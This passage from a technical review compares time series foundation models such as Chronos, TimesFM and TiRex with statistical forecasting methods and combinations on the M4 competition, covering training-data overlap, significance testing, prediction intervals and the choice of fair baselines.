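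Holding out the end of each series can also leak information about the test period when series end at different dates. If one stops in 2010 and a related one in 2015, the training history of the second covers the test period of the first. Meyer and colleagues note that standard splits typically set no common cut-off date across a collection. Ansari and colleagues say in a footnote that a rigorous test would use only series that start after the training data end. They considered the risk minimal because their training and zero-shot datasets share only broad subject areas. This argument is less convincing for M4, whose quarterly and yearly series come from the same database as the monthly series in Chronos's training data.

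The amount of training also differed greatly between frequencies. Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos for 200,000 steps with 256 examples per step, and about 30% of the examples were single real series rather than blends or synthetic data. The table shows the number of examples per M4 series if the program drew equally often from each of the 28 training datasets, an assumption that reproduces Yang and colleagues' estimate for the rain gauges. It also shows Ansari and colleagues' scores for the largest Chronos and the best statistical method they ran. The scores are weighted quantile losses, which are the quantile loss from the previous section averaged over nine levels and scaled by the size of the true values. Lower scores are better.

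| Frequency | Training examples per series | Chronos | Best statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 11 | 0.102 | 0.098 (Theta) |
| Daily | 130 | 0.021 | 0.023 (AutoARIMA) |
| Hourly | 1,300 | 0.025 | 0.041 (Theta) |
| Weekly | 1,500 | 0.038 | 0.050 (AutoARIMA) |

The hourly and weekly counts are far above the 8 to 20 exposures at which Yang and colleagues detected memorisation in Chronos. Their exposures were identical copies and these are varying excerpts, but Chronos may well have memorised parts of these histories. Its lead is also largest at these two frequencies, while on the monthly series, which had the least exposure in training, it loses to both Theta and AutoETS.

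Memorisation is only one possible explanation. Hourly and weekly series also have longer histories, and hourly data often combine a daily and a weekly cycle, which a statistical method with a single period of 24 cannot represent. Separating these explanations would require a version of Chronos trained without M4. The question matters less for M4 as a whole than it might appear from the table, because hourly and weekly series make up under 1% of the competition. The monthly result counts for much more, and training on the monthly histories was not enough to beat a standard statistical method.

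*Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of zero-shot that would rule out all these advantages. The training and test data must share no series, segment or time window. Developers must not use the test data to choose between versions of their model, which is tempting with M4 because the test values are public. The model must also forecast each series separately, which excludes the grouped forecasts that Chronos-2 can make.

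Taken literally, this definition disqualifies the original Chronos at every M4 frequency, because even the quarterly and yearly tests cover some of the same years as its training data. It would also disqualify TimesFM-3 if that model's web data cover the same years as M4. Developers can meet the definition by training only on simulated series, as Oreshkin and colleagues do, or by testing on data recorded after the model was trained.

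## How do current models score against M4's statistical methods and best entries?

The original Chronos lost to Theta on M4's monthly series, but it dates from early 2024. Ebrahim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on newer models. They scored TimesFM-3, TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and TiRex on M4's official test period, alongside statistical methods and the forecasts that the ten best M4 teams submitted in 2018.

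### The test on monthly series

The sample consists of 1,000 series drawn at random from the 32,581 monthly M4 series with at least 120 observations, or ten years, before the test period. Each method received the full history of a series and forecast the 18 months that M4 held back. Ebrahim and colleagues fitted the statistical methods with a standard software library at its default settings and downloaded the published forecasts for the 2018 entries. They first scored the downloaded forecasts on all 48,000 monthly series and reproduced the published M4 results, which confirms that their scoring matches the competition's.

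The ten-year minimum excludes 15,419 monthly series, almost a third of the total. The test also leaves out the yearly, quarterly, weekly, daily and hourly series, so the sample represents only about a third of M4. The sampled series have a median history of 281 months, compared with 202 for all monthly series. When Ebrahim and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the lengths of the 32,581 eligible series, TimesFM-3's OWA changed by only 0.001. Reweighting can't represent the excluded series, though, and the same study's experiment with shortened histories suggests that foundation models would do relatively better on those series.

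The table gives a selection of the results. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Type | sMAPE | MASE | OWA | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | M4 entry (2nd) | 7.82 | 0.889 | 0.831 | 9.85 |
| Smyl | M4 entry (1st) | 7.98 | 0.907 | 0.848 | 10.72 |
| TiRex | Foundation model | 8.04 | 0.916 | 0.855 | 10.77 |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov | M4 entry (6th) | 8.09 | 0.916 | 0.858 | 10.46 |
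| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 8.11 | 0.917 | 0.860 | 10.69 |
| TimesFM-3 | Foundation model | 8.05 | 0.929 | 0.862 | 10.69 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 8.15 | 0.922 | 0.864 | 11.03 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | Combination | 8.16 | 0.929 | 0.868 | 10.58 |
| AutoARIMA | Statistical method | 8.50 | 0.939 | 0.891 | 11.13 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Foundation model | 8.40 | 0.971 | 0.900 | 11.91 |
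| AutoETS | Statistical method | 8.45 | 0.966 | 0.900 | 11.82 |
| Comb | Combination | 8.50 | 0.982 | 0.911 | 12.65 |
| Theta | Statistical method | 8.59 | 1.006 | 0.926 | 13.00 |
| Naive2 | Naive rule | 9.22 | 1.092 | 1.000 | – |

TimesFM-3's OWA follows from its two error measures and those of Naive2:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8.05}{9.22}+\frac{0.929}{1.092}\right) = \frac{1}{2}(0.873+0.851) = 0.862$$

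TimesFM-3's OWA is 14% below Naive2's, 7% below Theta's, 5% below Comb's and 3% below AutoARIMA's. It beats the average of three statistical methods by only 1%, and it does worse than the competition's best entries, with an OWA 2% above Smyl's and 4% above FFORMA's.

TimesFM-3's narrow lead over the combination comes entirely from sMAPE, because the two have the same MASE. Most of its lead over AutoARIMA also comes from sMAPE. Its sMAPE is 5% lower than AutoARIMA's but its MASE is only 1% lower, so the two would look nearly level in a study that reported only MASE.

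Four of the 2018 entries beat every foundation model: FFORMA, Smyl's hybrid, and the entries by Jaganathan and Prakash and by Pawlikowski and colleagues. Two more, by Petropoulos and Svetunkov and by Fiorucci and Louzada, narrowly beat TimesFM-3. Petropoulos and Svetunkov's entry, a simple median of four statistical methods, also narrowly beat Chronos-2. However, the top two entries learned from thousands of M4 series, while TimesFM-3 came within 4% of them and, if Google's account of its training data is right, was not fitted to M4.

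Small choices in how a model is run matter when scores are this close. When Google evaluates TimesFM-3 on benchmarks, it forecasts each series twice, once as it is and once with every sign reversed, then flips the second forecast back and averages the two. It also rules out negative forecasts for series that are never negative. These settings improve TimesFM-3's score from 0.862 to 0.857. The table's score for TimesFM-2.5 already includes similar settings, and without them it is 0.874. The table therefore understates the improvement between versions, which is 0.007 with the settings and 0.012 without.

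The two best foundation models in the table, TiRex and Chronos-2, may have scored well partly because they trained on M4 histories. Ebrahim and colleagues did not check whether they had. TiRex's training data draw on the Chronos datasets, which include the monthly M4 histories. Ansari and colleagues excluded the test portions of every GIFT-Eval task from Chronos-2's training data but acknowledge some overlap with the earlier portions of the same datasets. Chronos-Bolt may also have trained on the monthly histories, but it only ties with AutoETS, so such training does not guarantee a good score.

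### Are the differences larger than chance?

FFORMA leads TimesFM-3 by 0.03 on this sample of 1,000 monthly series. M4 entries' scores shift by up to about that much between the sample and the full set of 48,000. Part of such a shift is common to all methods, because they all forecast the same series. For example, Smyl's entry and Legaki and Koutsouri's both score 0.012 worse on the sample than on the full set, so the gap between them is unchanged. A test of the differences between methods should therefore compare them series by series.

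Ebrahim and colleagues ranked 22 methods by MASE on each series, from 1 for the most accurate to 22 for the least, and averaged each method's ranks over the 1,000 series. If all the methods were equally good, each would average about 11.5. FFORMA has the best average, 9.85, and seasonal naive the worst, 16.44. Even the best method ranks only about tenth on average, so the order changes a lot from one series to the next.

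A first calculation, the Friedman test, asks whether such a spread of averages could arise by chance among equally good methods. The answer here is a clear no, with a probability below $10^{-100}$. The Nemenyi test then gives the smallest gap between two averages that counts as a real difference:

$$\text{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} = 3.59\,\sqrt{\frac{22 \times 23}{6 \times 1000}} = 1.04$$

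CD is the critical difference, $k$ is the number of methods and $N$ is the number of series. The constant $q$ grows with $k$ because more methods form more pairs (22 methods form 231), and some pairs would differ noticeably by chance alone.

The test shows no significant difference between FFORMA and nine other methods, whose average ranks are below 10.89 and therefore within 1.04 of FFORMA's. These are five other M4 entries, the combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA, and three foundation models (TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 and TiRex).

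The same threshold separates TimesFM-3 from AutoETS, Comb, Theta and Chronos-Bolt, but not from AutoARIMA, whose average rank is only 0.44 worse. A paired test over several forecast origins in the same study also found no significant difference between TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA. There is therefore strong evidence that TimesFM-3 beats some standard statistical methods on these series, but only weak evidence that it beats the best of them.

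Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that the methods are equally accurate. The critical difference shrinks as the number of series grows. With all 48,000 monthly series it would be about 0.15, and if the average ranks stayed the same, FFORMA's lead of 0.84 over TimesFM-3 would far exceed it.

Ranks also don't reflect the size of errors. A method that is slightly better on most series and much worse on a few will have a good average rank but a poor OWA. TiRex shows the opposite pattern, with the best OWA of the foundation models but the worst average rank of the ten leading methods. The combination outranks it despite a higher average MASE. The OWA is more useful for someone who forecasts thousands of series and cares about the size of the errors, while the average rank is more informative for someone who wants to know which method is likely to be closest on a single series.

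When accuracy is this close, running time and licensing may decide which method to use. In tests on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations, AutoARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, and TimesFM-3 took 0.025 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At those speeds, 48,000 series would take AutoARIMA about 32 hours and TimesFM-3 about 20 minutes. The combination is slower still because it includes AutoARIMA. However, Google's licence for TimesFM-3 forbids commercial use of the released model. Chronos-2 is about as accurate here and has no such restriction.

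### Prediction intervals

Foundation models do better on intervals than on single-number forecasts. Ebrahim and colleagues tested 80% intervals, which run from the 10th to the 90th percentile and should contain the true value 80% of the time. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the interval.

Coverage alone is a poor guide, since a method can reach 80% coverage with intervals that are too wide in some places and too narrow in others. The interval score therefore adds a penalty to the interval's width when the true value falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the true value and the nearer end.

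The invented yearly series from the first section had a true value of 135 in its first test year. An interval from 120 to 140 contains that value and scores its width, 20. An interval from 126 to 134 misses by 1 and scores its width plus a penalty, 8 + 10 = 18, which is slightly better because the interval is much narrower. An interval from 122 to 130 misses by 5 and scores 8 + 50 = 58. Dividing by the MASE denominator, which was 8 for this series, gives 2.5, 2.25 and 7.25.

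| Method | Coverage of 80% intervals | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 80.1% | 4.40 |
| Chronos-2 | 78.3% | 4.47 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 81.2% | 4.53 |
| TimesFM-3 | 76.1% | 4.54 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 80.0% | 4.70 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 78.9% | 4.76 |
| AutoARIMA | 77.9% | 4.91 |
| AutoETS | 78.4% | 4.98 |
| Theta | 72.3% | 5.36 |
| Seasonal naive | 78.0% | 6.56 |

All five foundation models, even Chronos-Bolt, which has a worse OWA than AutoARIMA, have better interval scores than every statistical method in the study. TiRex's interval score is 8% lower than the combination's, while its OWA is only 1.5% lower. The foundation models probably have better intervals because they learned from real series how far outcomes tend to fall from forecasts, while the statistical methods assume normally distributed errors.

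TimesFM-3's intervals are too narrow. About 24% of the true values fall outside them, compared with a target of 20%, and its predecessor's coverage is closer to the target. The study did not test whether the differences in interval score exceed chance. It also could not include the 2018 entries in the interval comparison because it had only single-number forecasts for them.

### The other five frequencies

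There is little evidence on how current models perform on M4's yearly, quarterly, weekly, daily and hourly series, which make up 52% of the dataset. No paper appears to report TimesFM-3's accuracy on any of them. Of these frequencies, the reported scores for Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 appear to cover only daily.

GIFT-Eval could fill this gap. Six of its 97 tasks are built from M4, one for each frequency, and Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* that these tasks duplicate the official M4 test. The benchmark's public repository has a file for each model with its score on every task, but papers usually print only the overall score. *Morpheus-2.0* (2026), for instance, lists overall MASE relative to seasonal naive as 0.667 for TimesFM-3, 0.678 for TiRex-2, 0.698 for Chronos-2 and 0.705 for TimesFM-2.5.

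Such figures are weak evidence of performance on M4. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, reproduced GIFT-Eval's overall scores for quantile loss by dividing a model's loss on each of the 97 tasks by that of seasonal naive and taking the geometric mean of the ratios. Every task has the same weight, so the 48,000 monthly M4 series together count as much as the single series of daily births in the United States. If the MASE figures are calculated in the same way, a model that scored 0.667 on each of the other 91 tasks but only tied with seasonal naive on the six M4 tasks would still score 0.684 overall.

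When a statistical method exceeded GIFT-Eval's time limit on a task, the benchmark's creators entered the seasonal naive result instead, and Chen and Wang found that the files do not mark where this happened. *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports identical losses for AutoARIMA and seasonal naive on all three tasks with five-minute traffic data from Seattle, likely because of this substitution. If the same thing happened on large M4 tasks, a model that appears to beat AutoARIMA there has beaten only the seasonal naive method.

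For the daily series, *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) gives five models' GIFT-Eval scores relative to seasonal naive. Scores below 1 are better than seasonal naive. Toto-2.0 is a foundation model from the software company Datadog.

| Model | MASE | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 (small) | 0.937 | 0.823 |
| Toto-2.0 | 0.970 | 0.852 |
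| TiRex-2 | 1.003 | 0.881 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.006 | 0.891 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.031 | 0.927 |

M4 uses a seasonal period of 1 for daily series, so seasonal naive repeats the last value. Three of the five models fail to improve on this forecast, and the best one improves on it by 6%. The models' ability to pick up weekly patterns seems to help little here. All five beat seasonal naive on quantile loss, which again suggests that their strength is in describing uncertainty. The comparison includes no other statistical method, so it does not show how Theta or AutoARIMA would have done.

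Stepka and colleagues report results for all six frequencies, but not for the released models. To study where in the training process to compute the loss, they trained small versions of several designs from scratch, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. Their training data included the M4 histories, so the forecasts are not zero-shot. The table shows the MASE of their better version of the Chronos-2 design, which has 28 million parameters, compared with 120 million in the released model.

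| Frequency | Small Chronos-2 | Seasonal naive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3.537 | 3.974 | −11% |
| Quarterly | 1.327 | 1.602 | −17% |
| Monthly | 1.123 | 1.260 | −11% |
| Weekly | 2.793 | 2.777 | +1% |
| Daily | 3.765 | 3.278 | +15% |
| Hourly | 1.166 | 1.193 | −2% |

This model is much weaker than the released Chronos-2, whose MASE on Ebrahim and colleagues' monthly sample was 30% below that of seasonal naive. This model's scores therefore don't show how well current models perform. They add to the evidence that daily series are hard to forecast, because even after training on the histories, this model is also less accurate on daily series than a forecast that repeats the last value.

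For the quarterly and yearly series, the comparison that includes statistical methods dates from October 2025 and covers older models. *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting* gives these weighted quantile losses:

| Method | Quarterly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.0 | 0.062 | 0.091 |
| Chronos-Bolt (205 million parameters) | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Chronos (710 million parameters) | 0.082 | 0.132 |
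| AutoARIMA | 0.079 | 0.125 |
| AutoETS | 0.079 | 0.111 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.119 | 0.161 |

TimesFM-2.0 has the lowest loss, 18% below that of AutoETS on the yearly series and 22% below on the quarterly series. But the first TimesFM was trained on M4 data, and version 2.0 may well have been too, so its lead is poor evidence of zero-shot skill. The original Chronos, which was not trained on the yearly or quarterly series, has a higher loss than AutoARIMA and AutoETS on both. Chronos-Bolt does slightly better than both statistical methods on the quarterly series, but AutoETS has an 8% lower loss on the yearly series.

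## How much does the choice of statistical baseline change the verdict?

Published comparisons on M4 disagree about whether foundation models beat statistical methods, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. This choice matters even within a single 2024 experiment, in which Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos on the 47,000 yearly and quarterly M4 series, which it had not trained on. The table gives the results for the largest version of Chronos. The quantile loss is weighted, as it was for the other M4 frequencies, and lower is better in every column.

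| Method | Yearly MASE | Quarterly MASE | Yearly quantile loss | Quarterly quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 3.974 | 1.602 | 0.161 | 0.119 |
| AutoARIMA | 3.730 | 1.276 | 0.130 | 0.082 |
| Chronos (710 million parameters) | 3.606 | 1.216 | 0.134 | 0.082 |
| AutoETS | 3.374 | 1.188 | 0.118 | 0.080 |
| AutoTheta | 3.124 | 1.193 | 0.115 | 0.079 |
| Four-method combination | 3.013 | 1.145 | 0.114 | 0.079 |

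On the yearly series, Chronos has a 9% lower MASE than seasonal naive and a 3% lower MASE than AutoARIMA. But its MASE is 7% higher than that of AutoETS, 15% higher than that of AutoTheta and 20% higher than that of the combination. Chronos would therefore have won a comparison that included only seasonal naive and AutoARIMA.

The combination follows the design of Petropoulos and Svetunkov's sixth-placed M4 entry. Its members are ARIMA, ETS, an optimised Theta and complex exponential smoothing (CES). The optimised Theta estimates from each series how much to exaggerate its ups and downs, while the original Theta uses a fixed amount. CES does not separate the level of a series from its trend. Ansari and colleagues added the combination after the first version of the Chronos paper, at a peer reviewer's suggestion.

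Ansari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Chronos significantly outperforms individual statistical methods on unseen data. They base this on an average that weights 27 datasets equally, so the 47,000 M4 series count as two datasets and five series of Australian electricity demand count as one. In that average, Chronos's MASE is 6% lower than AutoTheta's but only 2% lower than the combination's, and the combination has the slightly better average rank. Chronos's lead over the combination is larger in quantile loss, at 11%.

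The same baseline can perform differently from one comparison to another. On the yearly series, the quantile losses in the October 2025 comparison from the previous section are 6% lower than those given here for AutoETS and 4% lower for AutoARIMA. These differences, presumably due to software versions and settings, are as large as many of the disputed leads.

### Comparisons with single methods

In *MOMENT*, Goswami, Szafer and colleagues (2024) used sMAPE to compare their foundation model with individual statistical methods on a subset of M4. They call the test zero-shot, but they first used another dataset of the same frequency to train the part of the model that produces forecasts.

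| Frequency | MOMENT | Naive | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | AutoTheta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 14.84 | 16.33 | 16.19 | 14.06 | 14.04 |
| Quarterly | 12.02 | 11.65 | 10.86 | 10.24 | 10.21 |
| Monthly | 15.80 | 15.24 | 13.68 | 13.58 | 13.19 |

On the yearly series, MOMENT beats AutoARIMA, but its error is 6% higher than AutoTheta's. Its error is 18% higher than AutoTheta's on the quarterly series and 20% higher on the monthly series, and on both it is also less accurate than a forecast that repeats the last value. Goswami and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical methods did better, and that this task left the most room for improvement of all those they tried.

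AutoARIMA was the weakest of the three automatic methods on yearly series in both studies, but the strongest on Ebrahim and colleagues' sample of monthly series with long histories. A researcher who picks one method to represent classical forecasting can therefore choose a weak baseline without meaning to.

The most favourable recent result for foundation models also comes from a comparison with single methods. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, examined how much training data a classical method needs to match the best zero-shot model. They tested six versions of Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and a smaller model called Lag-Llama on 30 datasets. The baselines were seasonal naive, AutoETS, AutoARIMA and XGBoost, a machine-learning method based on decision trees. The table shows the MASE of the best zero-shot model and the best baseline when the baselines had all the training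 data.

| M4 dataset | Best foundation model | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 0.738 (Chronos-Bolt) | 0.996 (AutoARIMA) |
| Weekly | 0.509 (Chronos-Bolt) | 0.676 (AutoETS) |
| Daily | 0.558 (Moirai) | 0.563 (AutoARIMA) |
| Monthly | 0.357 (Moirai) | 0.351 (AutoARIMA) |

On the hourly and weekly data, no classical method matched the foundation model at any amount of training data, and the foundation model's error was about 25% lower at the largest amount. The daily and monthly results were nearly tied.

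These figures describe forecasts of averaged series, not of individual M4 series. Jerome and Simon took up to 200 series from each dataset, trimmed them to a common length, standardised them and averaged them into one. They then forecast at most five stretches in the last fifth of that average. Averaging cancels the irregular movements of individual series and leaves the patterns they share, so the result is much smoother than a typical M4 series.

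The setup also limited ETS and ARIMA to the latest 200 training values, just over eight days of hourly data, and to a seasonal period of at most 24. Weekly data with a yearly cycle need a period of 52, so these methods would fit a cycle that the data do not have. Chronos-Bolt could use up to 2,048 past values and had no limit on the seasonal period.

Leaving out a combination probably mattered less. Ansari and colleagues ran the four-method combination on all the hourly and weekly M4 series. Its MASE was 1.300 on the hourly series, against 0.682 for the original Chronos, and 2.394 on the weekly series, against 1.998. But Chronos had trained on the histories of these series. PatchTST, a neural network that they trained on the weekly M4 data, scored 1.996, almost the same as Chronos. Much of Chronos's weekly lead could therefore come from training on M4.

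Chronos-Bolt may have had the same advantage in Jerome and Simon's test. Amazon's list of 27 datasets that Chronos-Bolt had not seen includes the yearly and quarterly M4 series but not the hourly or weekly ones. Jerome and Simon's hourly series has 700 values, the same length as the shortest hourly M4 history without the official test period. The shortest complete series has 748. Their test stretches must therefore come from the histories, which were in the original Chronos's training data. If Chronos-Bolt also trained on those histories, the problem is more serious, because it had already seen the values that were averaged to produce its forecast targets.

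### The dispute over combinations

The best-known challenge to Chronos came in 2024 from Nixtla, which maintains StatsForecast, a widely used library of statistical methods, and sells its own foundation model, TimeGPT. Nixtla's *A Statistical Ensemble of traditional methods is 10% more accurate* reports a test of the same four-method combination on more than 50,000 series from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism forecasting competition. The combination was five times faster than the largest Chronos model, 10% more accurate in MASE and in a measure of the whole predicted distribution, and 11% more accurate in sMAPE.

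Nixtla had an obvious commercial interest in the outcome, but it published the code, and both sides used StatsForecast for their statistical methods. The code uses only the yearly and quarterly parts of M4, which was a fair choice for a zero-shot test because Chronos had trained on the other four frequencies. These 47,000 series are about 90% of those in the test. Nixtla also ran Chronos with the sampling settings in Amazon's own instructions.

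Oleksandr Shchur, one of Chronos's developers, replied on 3 April 2024 with a proposed addition to Nixtla's code. *Extend Chronos evaluation to all 28 datasets from the paper* (Shchur, 2024) covers more than 200,000 series, including retail, energy, transport and weather data. Shchur describes the combination as strong and Chronos's accuracy as comparable, which is a more modest claim than saying that Chronos beats statistical methods. He argued that Nixtla's original selection was too narrow, but did not dispute that the combination was more accurate on it.

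The reply did dispute the speed claim. On some of the added datasets, the combination took more than 24 hours, even though Shchur limited the statistical methods to the last 5,000 values of each series. Across all the datasets, Chronos was much faster on average. Nixtla had run the combination on a machine with 96 virtual processors and Chronos on a single graphics card, in batches of eight series. Shchur pointed out that the card could handle batches of 16 for the largest Chronos model and 64 for a small one. Nixtla closed the proposal in May without adding it to its code because it depended on other changes still under discussion.

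The speed dispute no longer matters much, because Chronos-Bolt's speedup over the original Chronos is much larger than the fivefold lead on the short series in Nixtla's test.

Both accuracy tests also contained a bug that put Chronos at a disadvantage. It shifted the bin numbers by one when the software converted Chronos's output back into ordinary values, and Amazon fixed it on 17 May 2024. For the invented yearly series used earlier to explain Chronos, one bin is worth 0.85, which is less than 1% of the forecast. But the MASE denominator for that series is only 8, so the shift could change the MASE by about 0.1. Ansari and colleagues report that fixing the bug significantly improved Chronos's results.

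Nixtla's finding still held for this kind of data after the correction. In Ansari and colleagues' corrected results, the combination has a lower MASE than the largest Chronos model on all eight M1, M3 and M4 datasets that Chronos had not trained on. The difference averages 9% (geometric mean).

Chronos matches the combination in the wider comparison because it does well on data that M4 mostly lacks. On hourly electricity load from Texas, for example, its MASE is 0.617, compared with 0.761 for seasonal naive and 1.308 for the combination. Nixtla and Shchur therefore reached different conclusions mainly because they chose different datasets. For M4, Nixtla's selection is more relevant because yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the competition.

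### Pretraining without competition data

In a later study, *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025) tried to compare pretrained and statistical models fairly. They argue that published comparisons underreport the accuracy of statistical methods. They work at Amazon, and two of them, Michael Mahoney and Andrew Gordon Wilson, also co-wrote the Chronos paper.

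They trained four neural network designs from scratch on 1.58 billion series of retail demand and on synthetic data, using no data from forecasting competitions. The designs included N-BEATS, PatchTST and a small version of Chronos-Bolt. The baselines were AutoARIMA, with settings suited to each frequency, and the four-method combination. The tests covered 15 datasets from M1, M3, M4 and the tourism competition, including every M4 frequency except hourly.

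Olivares and colleagues report that the statistical methods had the lowest errors on 11 of the 15 datasets and led overall by 8.2% in quantile loss and 20% in MASE. The table shows quantile losses for the four M4 frequencies with complete scores. It uses the versions of the PatchTST and Chronos-Bolt designs trained without competition data, and the last column shows the small Chronos-Bolt model that Amazon released.

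| Frequency | AutoARIMA | Combination | PatchTST design | Chronos-Bolt design | Released Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| Weekly | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Monthly | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.108 |
| Yearly | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.144 | 0.106 |

The results on M4 are mixed. The zero-shot designs do better on the daily series, the two sides are level on the monthly series, and the combination has a 5% lower loss than PatchTST on the yearly series. On the quarterly series, the combination scores 0.078 and AutoARIMA 0.079, compared with 0.085 for the network that the study lists as best.

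The quantile losses depend partly on how the study builds the combination's intervals. Olivares and colleagues average the four methods' forecasts and their variances, so if each method has a standard deviation of 8, the combination does too. They say they assume the methods' errors are independent, but then the standard deviation would be only 4. The larger value is more realistic, because methods fitted to the same history tend to make similar errors.

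The scores for point forecasts are harder to interpret. The measure that the study calls MASE sums the errors across all series and divides the total by the error of a naive forecast over the test period. Series with large values therefore count for more, and the scores are not comparable with MASE as M4 defined it.

| Frequency | AutoARIMA | Combination | PatchTST design | Chronos-Bolt design | Released Chronos-Bolt |
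|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.847 | 0.974 | 1.087 |
| Weekly | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.890 | 1.128 | 1.004 |
| Monthly | 0.839 | 0.811 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.948 |
| Quarterly | 0.874 | 0.838 | 0.795 | 1.082 | 0.887 |
| Yearly | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.700 | 0.988 | 0.789 |

Olivares and colleagues write that neural models never have the lowest MASE on any dataset, but their own scores contradict this. PatchTST beats both statistical methods on four of the five M4 frequencies, by 14% on the yearly series, and another of their networks, MQCNN, has the lowest weekly score in the clean comparison (0.861). They also write that the best neural scores on daily M4 data are 3.0 or higher, but PatchTST's is 0.847. The text may describe earlier results. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the claimed 20% advantage for statistical methods is unreliable, at least for M4.

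On Jerome and Simon's single averaged series, the small Chronos-Bolt had a 25% lower error than the best statistical method. On the 359 actual weekly M4 series, the same released model has a 15% higher quantile loss than AutoARIMA. This suggests that its lead depended on the averaging or on the restrictions on the statistical methods.

The study also ran the original release of TimesFM, which had trained on M4. Its quantile loss on the monthly series is 0.066, 31% below the combination's 0.096. Of all the methods that Ansari and colleagues ran on those series, the best was an N-BEATS network trained on M4 histories, which scored 0.093. TimesFM-3, a much later model that should not have trained on M4, leads a combination by only about 1% on monthly data. The original model's 31% lead is hard to explain unless its training data included M4's official test values.

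The released Chronos-Bolt is a less clear case. Olivares and colleagues classify all its M4 scores as not zero-shot, but Amazon says the model had not seen the yearly and quarterly series. If Amazon is right, the model's yearly loss of 0.106 counts as a zero-shot win over the combination, by 8%. However, the October 2025 comparison reports 0.121 for a larger Chronos-Bolt model on the same series, which is worse than the combination. The gap between the two studies' scores is larger than the 8% margin.

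This experiment tests how well retail data prepare a network for M4's mostly economic and financial series. The networks were also small. The Chronos-Bolt design had four encoder layers and trained for 50,000 steps. Better training data could change the outcome, since adding synthetic series to the retail data cut N-BEATS's quantile loss by 7%, from 0.116 to 0.108.

### What is a fair baseline?

Christoph Bergmeir, a forecasting researcher, argued in 2024 that the reported performance of foundation models often does not hold up on inspection because the statistical methods are badly implemented, selectively chosen or missing. Hyndman made the same criticism on 25 August 2026 in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, writing that researchers routinely compare foundation models with poorly tuned classical methods, or with single methods taken out of the combinations that made them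 strong, and then claim the foundation models are better. Hyndman also has a stake, having helped to develop the standard automatic ARIMA procedure and written a textbook with people from Nixtla.

The studies above support parts of the charge. MOMENT's tests, the first version of the Chronos paper and Jerome and Simon's study all lacked a combination. Some results also suggest faulty implementation. Olivares and colleagues point out that Moirai's developers reported a 94% improvement over ETS on the hourly M4 series, which means ETS's error was about 17 times as large as Moirai's. In Ansari and colleagues' results for the same series, AutoETS's quantile loss is only three times that of the largest Moirai. The two results use different measures, but that difference is too small to make a 17-fold gap plausible.

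The statistical methods in the Chronos comparison seem to have ignored weekly seasonality in daily data. Ansari and colleagues say that they used a seasonal period of 7 for daily series, but seasonal naive and plain naive have identical scores on every daily dataset for which they report both, as would happen if the period were 1. M4 itself uses a period of 1 for daily series, so this does not distort the M4 results, but it probably distorts the overall average. On daily cash machine withdrawals, which depend heavily on the day of the week, the combination's quantile loss is 0.293 and Chronos's is 0.156.

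Defenders of these comparisons can reply that practitioners use automatic methods with default settings. Few companies have a statistician who can tune a model for each of 50,000 series, and a foundation model needs no tuning either. Ansari and colleagues come close to this argument when they describe the statistical methods as "commonly used in a zero-shot setting". They kept the default settings for these methods except for the seasonal period and a limit on very long histories, and they did not tune the other models to each dataset.

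This reply is a reasonable defence against the demand for tuning, since a test against an expert's hand-built models would not answer the question most users have. It does not justify leaving out combinations, because a user can average the outputs of several automatic programs with a few lines of code and no expertise. Ebrahim and colleagues averaged three automatic methods, all with default settings, and closed most of the gap between AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3. The reply also does not excuse a wrong seasonal period, since anyone forecasting daily sales would know to set it to seven days.

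A combination takes more computing time because the user must run every member. Hyndman therefore recommends that organisations weigh total cost as well as error, and test the candidates on their own data from several forecast origins. Hyndman describes the statistical methods as cheap and fast, which is true for short series but not for the long ones in Shchur's comparison.

A fair comparison that allows averaging for statistical methods should also allow it for foundation models. A user with a graphics card could average the forecasts of Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM in far less time than AutoARIMA needs. None of the studies in this section compares a combination of foundation models with a combination of statistical methods.

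## Can linear regression match the foundation models?

Linear regression is a simpler baseline than the automatic statistical methods. It forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of recent values plus a constant, with no separate parts for trend and season. Several recent papers report that it can forecast about as well as foundation models. Most of their evidence comes from datasets other than M4, and the few M4 results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the regression.

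### From a series to a regression

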